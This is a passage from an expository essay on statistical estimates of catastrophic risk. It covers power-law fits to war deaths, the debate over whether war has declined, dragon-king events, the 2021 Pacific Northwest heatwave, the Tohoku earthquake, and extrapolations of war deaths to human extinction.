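Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied such a method to the 95 wars in the Correlates of War list. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, while earlier studies had concentrated on the tail. They found that 1950, the year the Korean War began, was the most likely date of a change towards less deadly wars. Slides by Hjort, published by the University of Oslo, give the type of curve they fit:

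P(deaths ≤ z) = (x/(1 + x))^a, where x = ((z − 1,000)/μ)^θ.

For large z, the probability that a war's size exceeds z is about a × (μ/z)^θ. This is a power law with tail exponent θ, but its height also depends on μ and a. If θ is 0.5, reducing μ to a quarter of its value halves the chance that a war exceeds any very large size, while the slope on logarithmic axes stays the same.

Braumoeller compared the slopes of the war-size distribution before and after possible dates of change. He found them almost identical and concluded that wars were as likely as ever to grow very large. Spagat objects that two distributions can have equal slopes and still differ, and the formula shows why. Nygård and colleagues gain precision by including the many smaller wars, but their result may therefore mostly reflect a change in those. It does not establish that the chance of a war becoming extremely large has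 fallen by the same factor.

The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by two members of the same team, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, put the clearest change in 1965. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that the change could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. He still thought that deaths before and after the change clearly differed.

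Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, developed and tested a method for detecting changes in heavy-tailed data, then applied it to several lists of wars. They found changes in 1910 and 1950, and possible ones in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. According to the University of York, they think peacekeeping and closer cooperation between countries may explain the improvement of the last 30 years. If the process has changed this often, in both directions, the wars since 1823 did not all come from one distribution, but there is also little assurance that the latest change will last.

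Braumoeller used change-point analysis to study how often countries start fighting. He divided the number of uses of armed force between states by the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight each other. Great powers could reach almost any state, while weaker states could reach only those within a certain distance. When a reporter showed Pinker an early draft, Pinker objected that some of these incidents could never have become wars, such as a US warship firing missiles at a country unable to respond. Braumoeller agreed and then counted only cases in which both sides used force.

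Braumoeller found that the rate rose gradually over most of the two centuries, then fell by more than 50% at the end of the Cold War, a drop he called enormous by the standards of conflict research. He is the best-known critic of the decline thesis, but he also thinks that wars between states have recently started less often. He disagrees with Pinker about the longer trend and about how large wars can become once they begin.

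### Which wars are in the data

The Correlates of War list omits many nineteenth-century wars because, for years before 1920, it counts a country as a state only if Britain and France recognized it. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note in *After the Hemoclysm* that the list therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China before 1884, which excludes the Opium Wars. The list also starts just after the Napoleonic Wars. Both omissions make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and hide a later decline.

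Spagat and his co-authors instead used a newer list, Project Mars, compiled by the political scientist Jason Lyall. It covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths. The armies need not belong to recognized states, so the list includes civil and colonial wars if the two sides fought direct battles. The researchers used the rate at which wars began from 1800 to 1950 to calculate how many to expect in the next 61 years. The table gives their results for all wars and for wars above the median size, along with the same calculation for their count of the largest wars.

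| Battle deaths | Expected 1951–2011 | Observed | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars in the list | 82 | 49 | below 0.01% |
| Above 4,178 | 40 | 28 | about 3% |
| Above 100,000 | 4 | 4 | 62% |

There is very strong evidence that conventional wars have become less frequent, but it comes from the smaller wars. Wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths have been as frequent since 1950 as they were on average from 1800 to 1950. But only three of the ten earlier wars of that size came before 1900. At the 1900 to 1950 rate, about eight would have been expected after 1950 rather than the four that occurred, and the chance of four or fewer is 8%. Whether very large wars have become rarer therefore depends on whether the first half of the twentieth century is treated as normal.

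The result for the largest wars also depends on the Korean War, which had at least 540,000 battle deaths. It began in 1950, so it falls in the earlier period in the table. If the dividing line were one year earlier, the later period would include five of the largest wars, compared with an expected number just below four.

Spagat and colleagues justify their date with historical research. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that the Korean War introduced the idea of limited war to American policy. North Korea tried to take the South, and then the United States and its allies tried to take the North. Both attempts failed with heavy losses, and the superpowers became more cautious about changing borders by force. This account is plausible and does not depend on the statistics. But historians chose the turning point knowing that no world war had followed, so their choice is not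 fully independent of the data.

Other data show less of a decline. Braumoeller counted wars between states, colonial wars and wars among non-state groups together, and found no change in the total number over 200 years. His count includes guerrilla wars, which Project Mars leaves out unless they also involved conventional battles. Some of the decline in conventional war may therefore be a shift to other ways of fighting, though Spagat and colleagues know of no purely unconventional war that would rank among the ten largest.

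Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, says that the Correlates of War list also omits some wars after 1945, such as those between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and between Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s. He agrees with Braumoeller that wars between states did not become less frequent during the Cold War. But he points out that there were arguably none from 2003 to 2020, the first 17-year gap since before Napoleon.

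That streak ended in September 2020, when Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh. A much larger war followed in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By March 2023, Spagat and colleagues thought it almost certainly ranked among the deadliest quarter of conventional wars since 1800. One war cannot reverse the decline in the number of wars, but it matters more to the comparison of the largest wars, which rests on four or five cases.

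### Battle deaths and other deaths

Most of these studies count only battle deaths, because records of civilian deaths are poor and disputed. Cirillo and Taleb's total of 73 million deaths in the Second World War is more than four times the number of battle deaths.

Battle deaths can fall without any decline in fighting. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them, so part of the apparent decline comes from better medicine. Better treatment may even keep some recent wars below the 1,000 deaths needed to enter the data. Spagat and colleagues accept this but regard saved lives as a real part of the decline. They are right when the aim is to estimate how many people a future war might kill, but Fazal's objection still applies to the question of whether countries have become less willing to fight. Braumoeller found no decline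 in the deadliness of wars even though medicine had improved, and took this as a sign that armies may be trying to kill more people than before.

Counting all deaths could also strengthen the case for a decline. Disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every US war before the Second World War. The Taiping Rebellion, one of the worst catastrophes of the nineteenth century, may have killed tens of millions of people in China. Project Mars lists about 100,000 battle deaths for it, which makes it a medium-sized war by that measure.

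### Total deaths or deaths per head

The choice between total deaths and deaths per head can reverse the trend. In the Project Mars data, just under 1.5 times as many soldiers died in battle per year after 1950 as in the nineteenth century. But as a share of the world population, battle deaths were more than twice as high in the nineteenth century.

National Geographic reported that Pinker prefers deaths per head because they allow comparisons between societies of different sizes over thousands of years. This measure also approximates a person's risk of dying in war. Braumoeller wanted to know how willing states are to fight, so he divided by the number of opportunities to fight instead of by population. Cirillo and Taleb quote the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked whether Pinker would be satisfied if wars killed two million people in a year once the world's population reached nine billion.

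Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that every additional person contributes equally to war. On that assumption, doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent. Population growth also lowers deaths per head, even if the number and size of wars stay constant. A war with a million deaths would have killed 100 out of every 100,000 people in 1800, when the world had about a billion, but would kill fewer than 13 today.

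Population is still relevant. Richardson expected the number of wars to increase in proportion to world population raised to the power of 0.57, so that doubling the population would lead to about 48% more wars. In his data, the number of wars had fallen slightly since 1820 while the population grew. He took this as a suggestion, "but not a conclusive proof", that mankind had become less warlike. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, similarly finds that wars have not become more severe despite strong population growth. Spagat and colleagues report that he estimated a probability of at least 66% that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947.

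So the same record can fit both no change in total deaths and a decline in deaths per head. Spagat and van Weezel had earlier found a shift towards smaller wars in 1950, but only when they divided deaths by world population. With the Project Mars data, dividing by population extends the evidence for a decline to larger wars. The evidence is strong for wars that kill at least 2.7 people per 100,000 (about 200,000 battle deaths today) and moderate for thresholds up to about 10 per 100,000 (about 800,000). Both thresholds are far below the 16.6 million deaths of the Second World War.

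The chance that a war kills 10 million people depends on the distribution of total deaths, and a decline in deaths per head is not enough to lower it. Deaths per head are the natural measure for estimating the chance that a war kills a tenth of humanity. The choice of measure also affects forecasts. If deaths grow with population, the death tolls of the worst wars should keep rising, while under Clauset's model only the share of humanity they kill would change.

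### The effect on the chance of another world war

The dispute matters less for the probability of a very large war than its tone suggests. If large wars, as Clauset defines them, now begin at their post-1940 rate of one every 12.8 years, and the share that grow to the size of the Second World War has not changed, his 43% chance of a war that size per century falls to about 28%. Applying the confidence interval for the change in rate, with the earlier rate held fixed, gives a range from about 9% to 60%.

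A lower figure would require evidence that large wars have also become less likely to grow into enormous ones. Braumoeller found no sign of that, but there are too few such wars for a convincing test. Assuming 50 wars per century and no change in the distribution of war sizes, he calculated a 13% chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world population, which the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) puts at 70 million or more. With half as many wars and nothing else changed, the chance would be about 7%.

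## Whether the largest events arise in the same way as smaller ones

The estimates for another world war are based mostly on much smaller wars. Clauset fitted his curve to 51 wars, more than half of which killed fewer than 27,000 soldiers each, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Smaller wars are evidence about a huge one only if the same process produces both, and this condition also applies to epidemics, heatwaves and earthquakes.

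### What a common process means

Suppose that ordinary events occur at a yearly rate λ₁, and that a separate mechanism produces events at a rate λ₂. The yearly rate of events larger than x is then

λ₁ × P₁(size > x) + λ₂ × P₂(size > x).

If the separate mechanism has not yet produced an event, the record contains only ordinary events, and no fit to it can be used to estimate λ₂ or P₂.

With ξ = 1, the invented record of 40 events in 200 years gave a 2% chance per century of an event with more than 100 million deaths. If another mechanism also caused such an event once every 500 years on average, the true chance would be 20% per century. But there is a 67% chance that this mechanism would cause no such event in 200 years, and the fitted curve would then be exactly the same. By van Dantzig's bound, 200 years without such an event show only that its rate is probably below 1.5% a year.

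The fitted curve can also overestimate the probability of the largest events. The process that makes ordinary events grow may stop working above some size, and the record may contain no sign of this either.

Events that look very different can arise from the same process. Terrorists have killed with knives and with airliners, yet Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found that the death tolls of attacks approximately follow a single power law. They suggested that the number of people attackers can kill grows exponentially with planning time, but that longer planning also gives the authorities more time to find them. If the chance of staying undiscovered falls exponentially with time, death tolls follow a power law for the same reason as in the model of epidemic growth. The tail exponent is the rate at which that chance falls divided by the growth rate of deaths. The same curve would apply to attacks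 with a new weapon only if the weapon left this ratio unchanged.

### Power laws in disaster deaths

A power law has no typical size. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) explains why many people take this as a sign that one mechanism operates at every scale. On that view, a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one but keeps growing.

Death tolls from many kinds of disaster have roughly this shape. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fitted power laws to an international database of disasters from 1900 to 2013.

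| Disaster | Events in the data | Deaths above which the curve applies | Density exponent | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 912 | 1,000 | 1.51 ± 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Storms | 2,653 | 100 | 1.65 ± 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Wildfires | 146 | 50 | 1.51 ± 0.01 | 2.0 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 1,062 | 100 | 1.81 ± 0.12 | 1.2 |
| All disasters | 16,295 | 5,000 | 1.48 ± 0.03 | 2.1 |

The curves apply from these thresholds up to the largest event in the data. That range is short for wildfires. The 146 fires killed 3,665 people in total, so the largest was at most about 70 times the threshold. The error of 0.01 for wildfires looks too small, since the standard error would be about 0.04 even if all 146 fires were above the threshold. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti did not compare the power laws with log-normal curves.

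They found similar exponents for wars, between 1.54 and 1.64, and suggested that wars and disasters may have subtly similar mechanisms. But the combined data for all disasters, which include droughts, epidemics, earthquakes and transport accidents, also have a power-law tail. A mixture of unrelated causes can therefore produce a straight line on logarithmic axes, so such a line is weak evidence of a common process.

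The physical sizes of natural hazards follow power laws less consistently. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (Corral and González, 2018) found a power law without an upper cut-off for Californian earthquakes and for fireballs from objects that hit the atmosphere. Rainfall and tropical cyclones follow one only up to a certain size, so extrapolating from moderate events would overestimate the largest ones. A truncated log-normal describes sinkholes and wildfires better, although wildfires may follow a power law over part of their range.

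### Dragon kings

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette used the term "dragon kings" for extreme events that have a mechanism of their own and are larger or more frequent than the curve for other events implies. He chose "king" because a king's fortune can lie far above the curve that fits his subjects' wealth, and "dragon" because a dragon is a different kind of animal. The usual mechanism is positive feedback, in which growth causes further growth.

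The simplest sign of a dragon king is a point far above the line fitted to the other events, or a bump at the end of the distribution. When engineers put a composite material under constant stress, the energies of the small cracks follow a power law. The final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest of those cracks, because a crack runs through the whole sample.

Evidence that the largest events arise differently sometimes appears only when events are measured in another way. The Nasdaq stock index falls 10% in a day about once in four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen once in about 4 million years, yet markets have had many crashes of that size. Sornette and a colleague therefore measured each uninterrupted run of losses as a single event. One curve fitted about 99% of the runs, but not the largest ones.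 According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), extreme runs of losses are 10 to 100 times more frequent than the curve implies.

Experiments on epileptic seizures provide more direct evidence because the researchers changed the mechanism, giving rats a drug that strengthens the connections between neurons. In nine rats on a low dose, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable dose, the distribution also had a bump of very large seizures.

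A single outlier is much weaker evidence that the largest events arise differently. Sornette's example is Paris, which is several times larger than one would expect from the sizes of other French cities. But under a power law with a tail exponent of a, the largest value is more than r times the second-largest with probability r^(−a). City sizes have an exponent of about 1, so about one country in five should have a largest city more than five times the size of its second-largest. The centuries of centralized government that Sornette describes are better evidence that Paris is special than its relative size is.

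Researchers can formally test whether the few largest events could come from the same distribution as the rest, as in *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (2014). Such a test has almost no statistical power for wars. With Clauset's tail exponent of 0.53, the largest war would have to be about 285 times as deadly as the second-largest to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the Second World War were the second-largest, the largest would need 4.7 billion battle deaths. A war that arose through a different mechanism could therefore kill hundreds of millions of people and still appear to fit the same distribution as the others.

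Sornette also argues that dragon kings can be more predictable than other extremes, because the mechanism behind them produces warning signs. For example, the European aerospace industry uses the sounds of cracking to assess the reliability of its composite pressure tanks. Engineers can learn the signs by breaking many similar tanks, but researchers have no comparable way to learn the warning signs of world wars.

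### How wars grow

Watching how events grow would give better evidence of a common process. Clauset and three political scientists did this for wars in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. Using data from 1946 to 2008, they divided each year's battle deaths in a war by the previous year's to get a multiplier. A war with 2,000 deaths in one year and 6,000 in the next has a multiplier of 3.

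The data give 1,415 multipliers, each the ratio of one year's deaths to the previous year's, from 188 civil wars and 97 from 18 wars between states. In civil wars, the most common multiplier is 1, partly because the compilers of the data often divided a total evenly among several years. A tenfold rise is about as likely as a tenfold fall. Each further year of war carries a risk of about 10% that deaths at least double and about 1% that they rise tenfold or more. The tails of the distribution follow a power law with a density exponent of about 2, so a hundredfold rise is about a tenth as likely as a tenfold one.

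The multipliers for the two kinds of war are statistically indistinguishable overall, but very large civil wars behave differently. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tend to become less deadly the following year, and the tendency gets stronger as the number of deaths increases. The study suggests several reasons but does not test them: a single country has a limited population to draw on, rebels have trouble recruiting and paying more fighters, and exhaustion or foreign pressure may set in.

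Wars between states show no such tendency. Governments can raise taxes and conscript soldiers, and allies or neighbours can join in, as they did in 1914. But there are just 97 multipliers, and only some come from very deadly years, so a moderate tendency to de-escalate could easily have gone unnoticed.

Clauset and his co-authors then simulated whole wars. For each one they drew a duration T, a number of deaths x₁ for the first year and a series of multipliers m₁, m₂ and so on. The total is

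X = x₁ × (1 + m₁ + m₁m₂ + m₁m₂m₃ + …), with T terms in the brackets.

If a four-year war kills 2,000 people in its first year and the yearly death toll is then multiplied by 3, 1 and 5 in turn, the war kills 2,000 + 6,000 + 6,000 + 30,000 = 44,000 people. Without escalation it would kill 8,000.

For civil wars, they drew every input from the data, taking each multiplier from years with a similar number of deaths. The simulated sizes closely match the real ones, although the researchers adjusted nothing to make them fit. When they instead kept deaths constant from year to year, the simulation produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. The inputs come from the same wars, so the match is not an independent test, but it does show that a series of random multipliers is enough to explain the sizes.

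The result for wars between states is weaker. There were too few yearly figures to use the same method, so the researchers took the starting sizes of civil wars and multiplied them by 20. They also used the yearly multipliers from civil wars, but left out the tendency of large civil wars to de-escalate. The resulting sizes were close to those of the 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, but included slightly too few of the largest. Drawing two multipliers for each year gave a better match, as did some other variants. No data on individual wars directly support the factor of 20 or the second multiplier.

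The study concludes that large wars are not unusually long. This conclusion fits civil wars better than wars between states, where duration accounts for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of deaths and very large wars are rarely short.

A different mechanism can also reproduce the sizes of wars. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, started from single attacks and battles, whose death tolls follow power laws with density exponents around 2.5. They simulated wars as sums of such events, with the number of events varying widely from war to war. The exponents for whole wars were mostly between 1.5 and 1.7, the range that studies of real wars report. Very large totals arise when a war has both many events and a high share of deadly ones. We therefore cannot identify how wars grow from the distribution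 of their sizes alone.

Both simulations support the idea that the same process produces wars of all the sizes on record. Extending that idea to larger wars requires assuming that a war with 5 million deaths in a year has the same 1% chance of a tenfold rise as a war with 5,000. The multipliers in the escalation study all come from wars after 1945, none of which was nearly as large as a world war.

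### What could limit or enlarge a war

In 2004, the political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argued that enormous wars are rarer than a power law implies. They suggested that public pressure for peace increases as a war draws in more of the population, and that a very large war becomes too complex for governments to manage. Both effects are plausible, but the world wars show that governments can resist that pressure and cope with that complexity for years.

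Another argument is that armies could not keep fighting after most of the population had died. This is a strong objection to extending the curve towards human extinction if the killing requires soldiers, supplies and orders. It is much weaker if weapons can do the killing within hours, or if famine and disease keep killing people after the fighting ends.

Military technology used to limit the number of people a war could kill more than it does now. The Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870 may have killed more than half the population of Paraguay, and about 5% of the combined population of the four countries involved, but the armies of the time could not spread such destruction around the world. Nuclear weapons largely removed that limit, and biological or autonomous weapons might do so as well. Researchers disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a worldwide famine, but even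 without one, a large nuclear exchange could kill far more people than any war on record.

Technology can also make wars less deadly. A weapon that is twice as accurate needs only about an eighth of the explosive power to have the same effect on its target, so armies with precise weapons may achieve their aims with fewer deaths.

A nuclear war would be a good candidate for a dragon king. It could reach its full size without years of escalation, and the data include only one war in which a country used nuclear weapons, when no other country had them. Fear of nuclear war may also have prevented some conventional wars between great powers. The curve fitted to past wars could then give too high a probability for wars the size of the Second World War and too low a probability for wars several times larger.

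The estimated risk of the largest wars could change substantially if they arise differently from smaller ones. Clauset's curve implies about 0.05 wars per century with more than a billion battle deaths. An illustrative yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war on that scale would add 0.1 per century, twice the curve's figure. That probability can't be tested against the sizes of past wars, so an estimate would have to come from evidence about crises, false alarms and military plans.

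### Temperatures above the estimated maximum

In a few cases, researchers had enough data on a natural hazard to fit a tail before a much larger event occurred. In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke temperature records by several degrees. It caused hundreds to more than a thousand excess deaths, according to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026).

Summer maximum temperatures usually give a negative ξ, so the fitted distribution has an upper limit. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) found that the heat exceeded the limit implied by earlier years, even after they allowed for global warming. Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, a member of the team, told E&E News that "our standard methods of evaluation didn't work". In a separate study, Bercos-Hickey and colleagues analysed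 each weather station on its own and had the same problem.

A fitted maximum is very sensitive to ξ. For yearly maxima with location μ and scale σ, the fitted maximum is μ + σ/|ξ| when ξ is negative. If σ is 2°C, this is 8°C above μ when ξ is −0.25, but 13°C above it when ξ is −0.15. Seventy summers of data are barely enough to distinguish these values of ξ. A negative ξ may describe the record well, but the maximum it implies is an uncertain estimate and should not be treated as a physical limit.

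Philip and colleagues refitted the curve with the 2021 temperatures included, which guaranteed that the event would be possible under the new fit. But Bercos-Hickey and colleagues found that including them made the fit noticeably worse at many stations, a sign that the 2021 temperatures might come from a different distribution than those of earlier years.

In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) looked for a model that would have treated the heatwave as possible using only data from 1950 to 2020. They used data from 438 stations and added information in four steps.

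| Information in the model | Stations where 2021 exceeded the estimated maximum |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, with greenhouse gases | over 38% |
| Also drought, El Niño and urban growth | over 28% |
| Also the similarity of climate at nearby stations | 10.3% |
| Also the tendency of one heatwave to hit many stations | 3.4% |

Pooling the stations made the largest difference. Estimates for a station that has never had an extreme heatwave can use data from neighbouring stations that have, and the combined estimate of ξ depends less on a few hot days at one place. In the last model, the 95% intervals for the maximum included the 2021 temperatures at every station.

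This does not prove that the model would have given a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues chose it after the heatwave, to make the event easier to explain. Also, a temperature just below the estimated maximum is possible under the model but may still be very unlikely.

The weather pattern was only partly new. As in many heatwaves, high pressure trapped sinking air over the region, and the air warmed as it was compressed. In 2021, condensation in a band of moist air over the Pacific had also heated the air several days earlier. *Extremes on Rewind* notes that similar ingredients were present in past heatwaves, but that several were exceptionally strong that year. The heatwave therefore falls between an ordinary extreme and a dragon king.

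Forecasters had predicted the unprecedented temperatures several days ahead, because their models calculate how air moves and warms, which does not require an earlier example of the same heat. Physical knowledge was less helpful for estimating the long-run probability. In one large set of climate simulations, comparably extreme heat occurred only about once in 100,000 years. Either the region was extraordinarily unlucky or the simulations left out something important.

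Engelke and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models that learn from past weather generalize less well than physical models to record-breaking weather. More recent evidence contradicts this for heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because most of them compared a single physical simulation with AI models trained to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which necessarily understates extremes.

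Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts for 2022 that each gave a full set of possible outcomes. Two AI models scored 21% and 24% better than the leading European physical model at predicting, three days ahead, whether a heat record would be broken. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every outcome in the physical model's forecast, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI models. The AI models' advantage was smaller when the researchers used weather station measurements, and results were mixed with another reference dataset.

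The test covers one year and one variable. Records in it are also fairly common, because a temperature only has to exceed the highest from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. The AI models had probably learned from similar heat elsewhere, which is a form of pooling. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that such models fail in conditions beyond those in their training data.

### Pooling fault zones

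On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off the Tohoku region of Japan and the tsunami that followed killed nearly 20,000 people. The official hazard map had put the largest earthquake expected there at about magnitude 7.7. An earthquake's seismic moment measures its size by the area of fault that slips, the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. The moment grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so the Tohoku earthquake's moment was about 125 times that of the largest expected earthquake.

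Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, blame Japan's far too low estimate of the maximum earthquake size on the idea that each fault segment has its own characteristic earthquake, with a maximum set by the segment's length or by the largest event in its history. This idea treats large earthquakes as special, and Sornette had listed characteristic earthquakes as possible dragon kings because some faults seem to have too many large events. Other seismologists replied that the excess disappears when one stops dividing the region into separate faults.

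Even the local record would have contradicted the map if it had been used differently. Kagan and Jackson fitted a power law with a gradual cut-off to earthquakes from 1977 to 2010 in the zone from Japan to Kamchatka. Around the cut-off, which they call the corner magnitude, large earthquakes become clearly rarer than the power law implies. They estimated the corner magnitude at 8.7, with a lower limit of 8.2. Thirty-four years of moderate earthquakes were enough to estimate the slope of the curve, but not to set an upper limit on the corner magnitude.

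Pooling data across zones provides more large events. Kagan and Jackson compared 18 subduction zones, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, and found no significant differences in slope or corner magnitude. A 2004 analysis of all subduction zones together had already put the corner magnitude at 9.0 or higher. Some 110 years of records from the 18 zones are equivalent to almost 2,000 years of observing one average zone. Even without Tohoku, four of the zones had an earthquake of at least magnitude 9 in that period, or about one per 500 zone-years.

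Knowledge of plate motion supplies a check that does not depend on seeing the largest earthquakes. Earthquake moments have a tail exponent β of about 0.6 to 0.67, equivalent to a ξ of 1.5 to 1.7, so a power law without a ceiling would imply an infinite mean, as it does for wars. But the plates move at a known speed, and earthquakes can release only as much moment as that motion builds up. With a sharp ceiling M_max, the average moment released per year is

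α₀ × M₀^β × (β/(1 − β)) × M_max^(1 − β),

where α₀ is the yearly rate of earthquakes larger than M₀. Moderate earthquakes determine α₀ and β. Setting the result equal to the moment that plate motion builds up each year then gives the ceiling. With a gradual cut-off in place of the sharp one, Kagan and Jackson obtained corner magnitudes between about 9.0 and 9.7 for all the zones.

The method is less precise than it sounds. If β is ⅔, the ceiling grows with the cube of the yearly moment, so doubling the estimated yearly moment raises the ceiling eightfold, or by 0.6 units of magnitude. That estimate is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how deep the locked part of a fault reaches or how much of the motion happens without earthquakes. Before 2011, published estimates of the upper magnitude ranged from 8.3 to 9.6. *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012)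 points out that two earlier results, a common maximum for all zones and a global estimate of 9.6, together implied that every major zone could exceed magnitude 9. Pooling would thus have allowed for the Tohoku earthquake, but some other respectable estimates did not.

The pooled curve also predicted frequency well. With parameters estimated before the giant earthquakes of 2004 and 2011, it implies 5.2 earthquakes of at least magnitude 9 per century worldwide, and five occurred in the last 100 years. Kagan and Jackson call such close agreement a coincidence, because chance variation would usually produce a larger difference.

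For Tohoku, Kagan and Jackson estimate one such earthquake every 300 to 400 years. The historical record fits this less well than they suggest. If no comparable earthquake struck between 869 and 2011, a gap that long would have only a 4% probability with a return period of 350 years. A separate estimate of 500 to 1,000 years fits better, though Kagan and Jackson note that an earthquake in 1611 may have been about as large.

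The length of the zone in which aftershocks occur increases with seismic moment in the same way across all magnitudes, and the earthquakes of 2004 and 2011 lie close to the line for smaller ones. This is better evidence of a common process than a straight line in a plot of frequencies, because it concerns how the fault breaks and not only how often.

Even so, the frequency of the largest earthquakes remains uncertain. The return period for an earthquake of magnitude 10 somewhere in the world is about 475 years with one form of gradual cut-off in the curve and 1,750 years with another.

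Researchers who study wars and pandemics can only partly use these methods. They can pool civil wars from many countries, as the escalation study did, or local outbreaks from many regions. But they can't do the same for global wars and pandemics, because there is only one world to observe. Also, nothing comparable to plate motion determines the average number of deaths per century. The world population limits the size of a single catastrophe, but not how often catastrophes of a given size occur.

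## From a fitted tail to a probability of human extinction

A fitted curve gives a probability for any death toll, including the whole world population. Several people have calculated that last probability and treated it as the probability of human extinction. For war, their estimates range from about 1 in 8,000 a year to less than 1 in 100 billion, although they use overlapping records.

### Extending the war curve to everyone alive

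In *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller gave any one war about 3 chances in 10,000 of causing 8 billion deaths. Clauset's fit leads to the same figure. In his data, 51 of 95 wars exceed 7,061 battle deaths, and the tail exponent above that threshold is 0.53, so the chance for a given war is

(51/95) × (8,000,000,000/7,061)^(−0.53) = 0.00033.

With a new war every 1.91 years, this adds up to 1.7% per century. Moving the exponent by one standard error either way changes the chance per war to 1.3 or 8.8 in 10,000. The researcher Stephen Clare started from Braumoeller's figure, allowed for the possibility that wars have become rarer since 1945, and put the chance of an extinction-level war between 2023 and 2099 at 0.95%, or about 0.012% a year.

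These calculations apply a curve for battle deaths to everyone alive, though no war could involve 8 billion soldiers. Counting civilian deaths raises the estimate, because extinction then requires fewer battle deaths. If one civilian dies for every soldier, it requires 4 billion, and the chance per war becomes about 4.8 in 10,000.

The curve also gives each war about 1 chance in 10,000 of killing at least 80 billion people, ten times as many as are alive. These impossible wars make up almost a third of the 3 chances in 10,000. The full figure holds only if every war that the curve places above the world population would kill everyone. If the curve stops at the world population instead, the chance of killing everyone is zero. How the tail ends therefore matters even more here than it did for the mean number of deaths.

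People are also born during a long war, so one that killed 8 billion people over a century would not necessarily end humanity. The world population grew by about 5% between 1939 and 1945, despite the Second World War.

### Annual deaths as a share of humanity

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) avoids this last problem by using the share of humanity that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000, civilians included, so extinction means a share of 100% in one year. Grilo fitted a power law to the two worst years, then the three worst, and so on up to all 601. The table shows three of these fits, with the tail exponents that their results imply.

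| Years in the fit | Lowest annual share included | Implied tail exponent | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 48% | 0.034% | about 1.0 | about 0.012% |
| Worst 22% | about 0.1% | about 1.4 | about 0.001% |
| Worst 32 years | about 0.6% | about 4.4 | 0.0000000009% |

The top row agrees with Clare's estimate, and the bottom row is more than ten million times lower. Grilo trusts the bottom row most, because the most extreme years should be the best guide to extinction, and considers 32 points a large enough sample.

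Extreme value theory is also a reason to use a high threshold, but the 32 years are not independent events. According to Grilo, the worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century because of the Thirty Years' War. That war spanned 31 calendar years, from 1618 to 1648, so the bottom row may describe little more than a single war. The 30 worst years all have shares between about 0.6% and 1%. A power law fitted to such similar values has to be very steep, but their similarity is weak evidence about how much larger the next great war could be.

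The seventeenth-century figures also include a large correction for missing records. At Grilo's request, Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, guessed that they contain 3 to 5% of the actual deaths in 1400, about 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900, but he warned that this was hardly better than a wild guess. The correction multiplies the recorded deaths around 1630 by about 12. If nearly all of the 30 worst years belong to the Thirty Years' War, the corrected data imply roughly 100 million conflict deaths worldwide in three decades, when about 540 million people were alive. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

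Grilo attributes the steep end of the tail to the fact that deaths cannot exceed the world population. But that limit hardly affects the curve where deaths are only 1% of the population, so something else must be responsible, such as the long war or the correction.

The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of years. Grilo also fitted the 111 distributions in a software library to the worst tenth of the years. Across these fits, the median chance of extinction was zero and the mean was 0.59% a year, which would amount to 45% per century. The power law gave zero, to the computer's precision, while the generalized Pareto distribution gave 0.035% a year. In an earlier analysis of combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, which used the logarithms of the annual shares, the power law instead gave 0.012% and the generalized Pareto distribution gave exactly zero. Grilo accepts that the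 software's measure of fit does not reliably identify the better curve, and so relies more on the repeated power-law fits.

### Power laws for biological attacks

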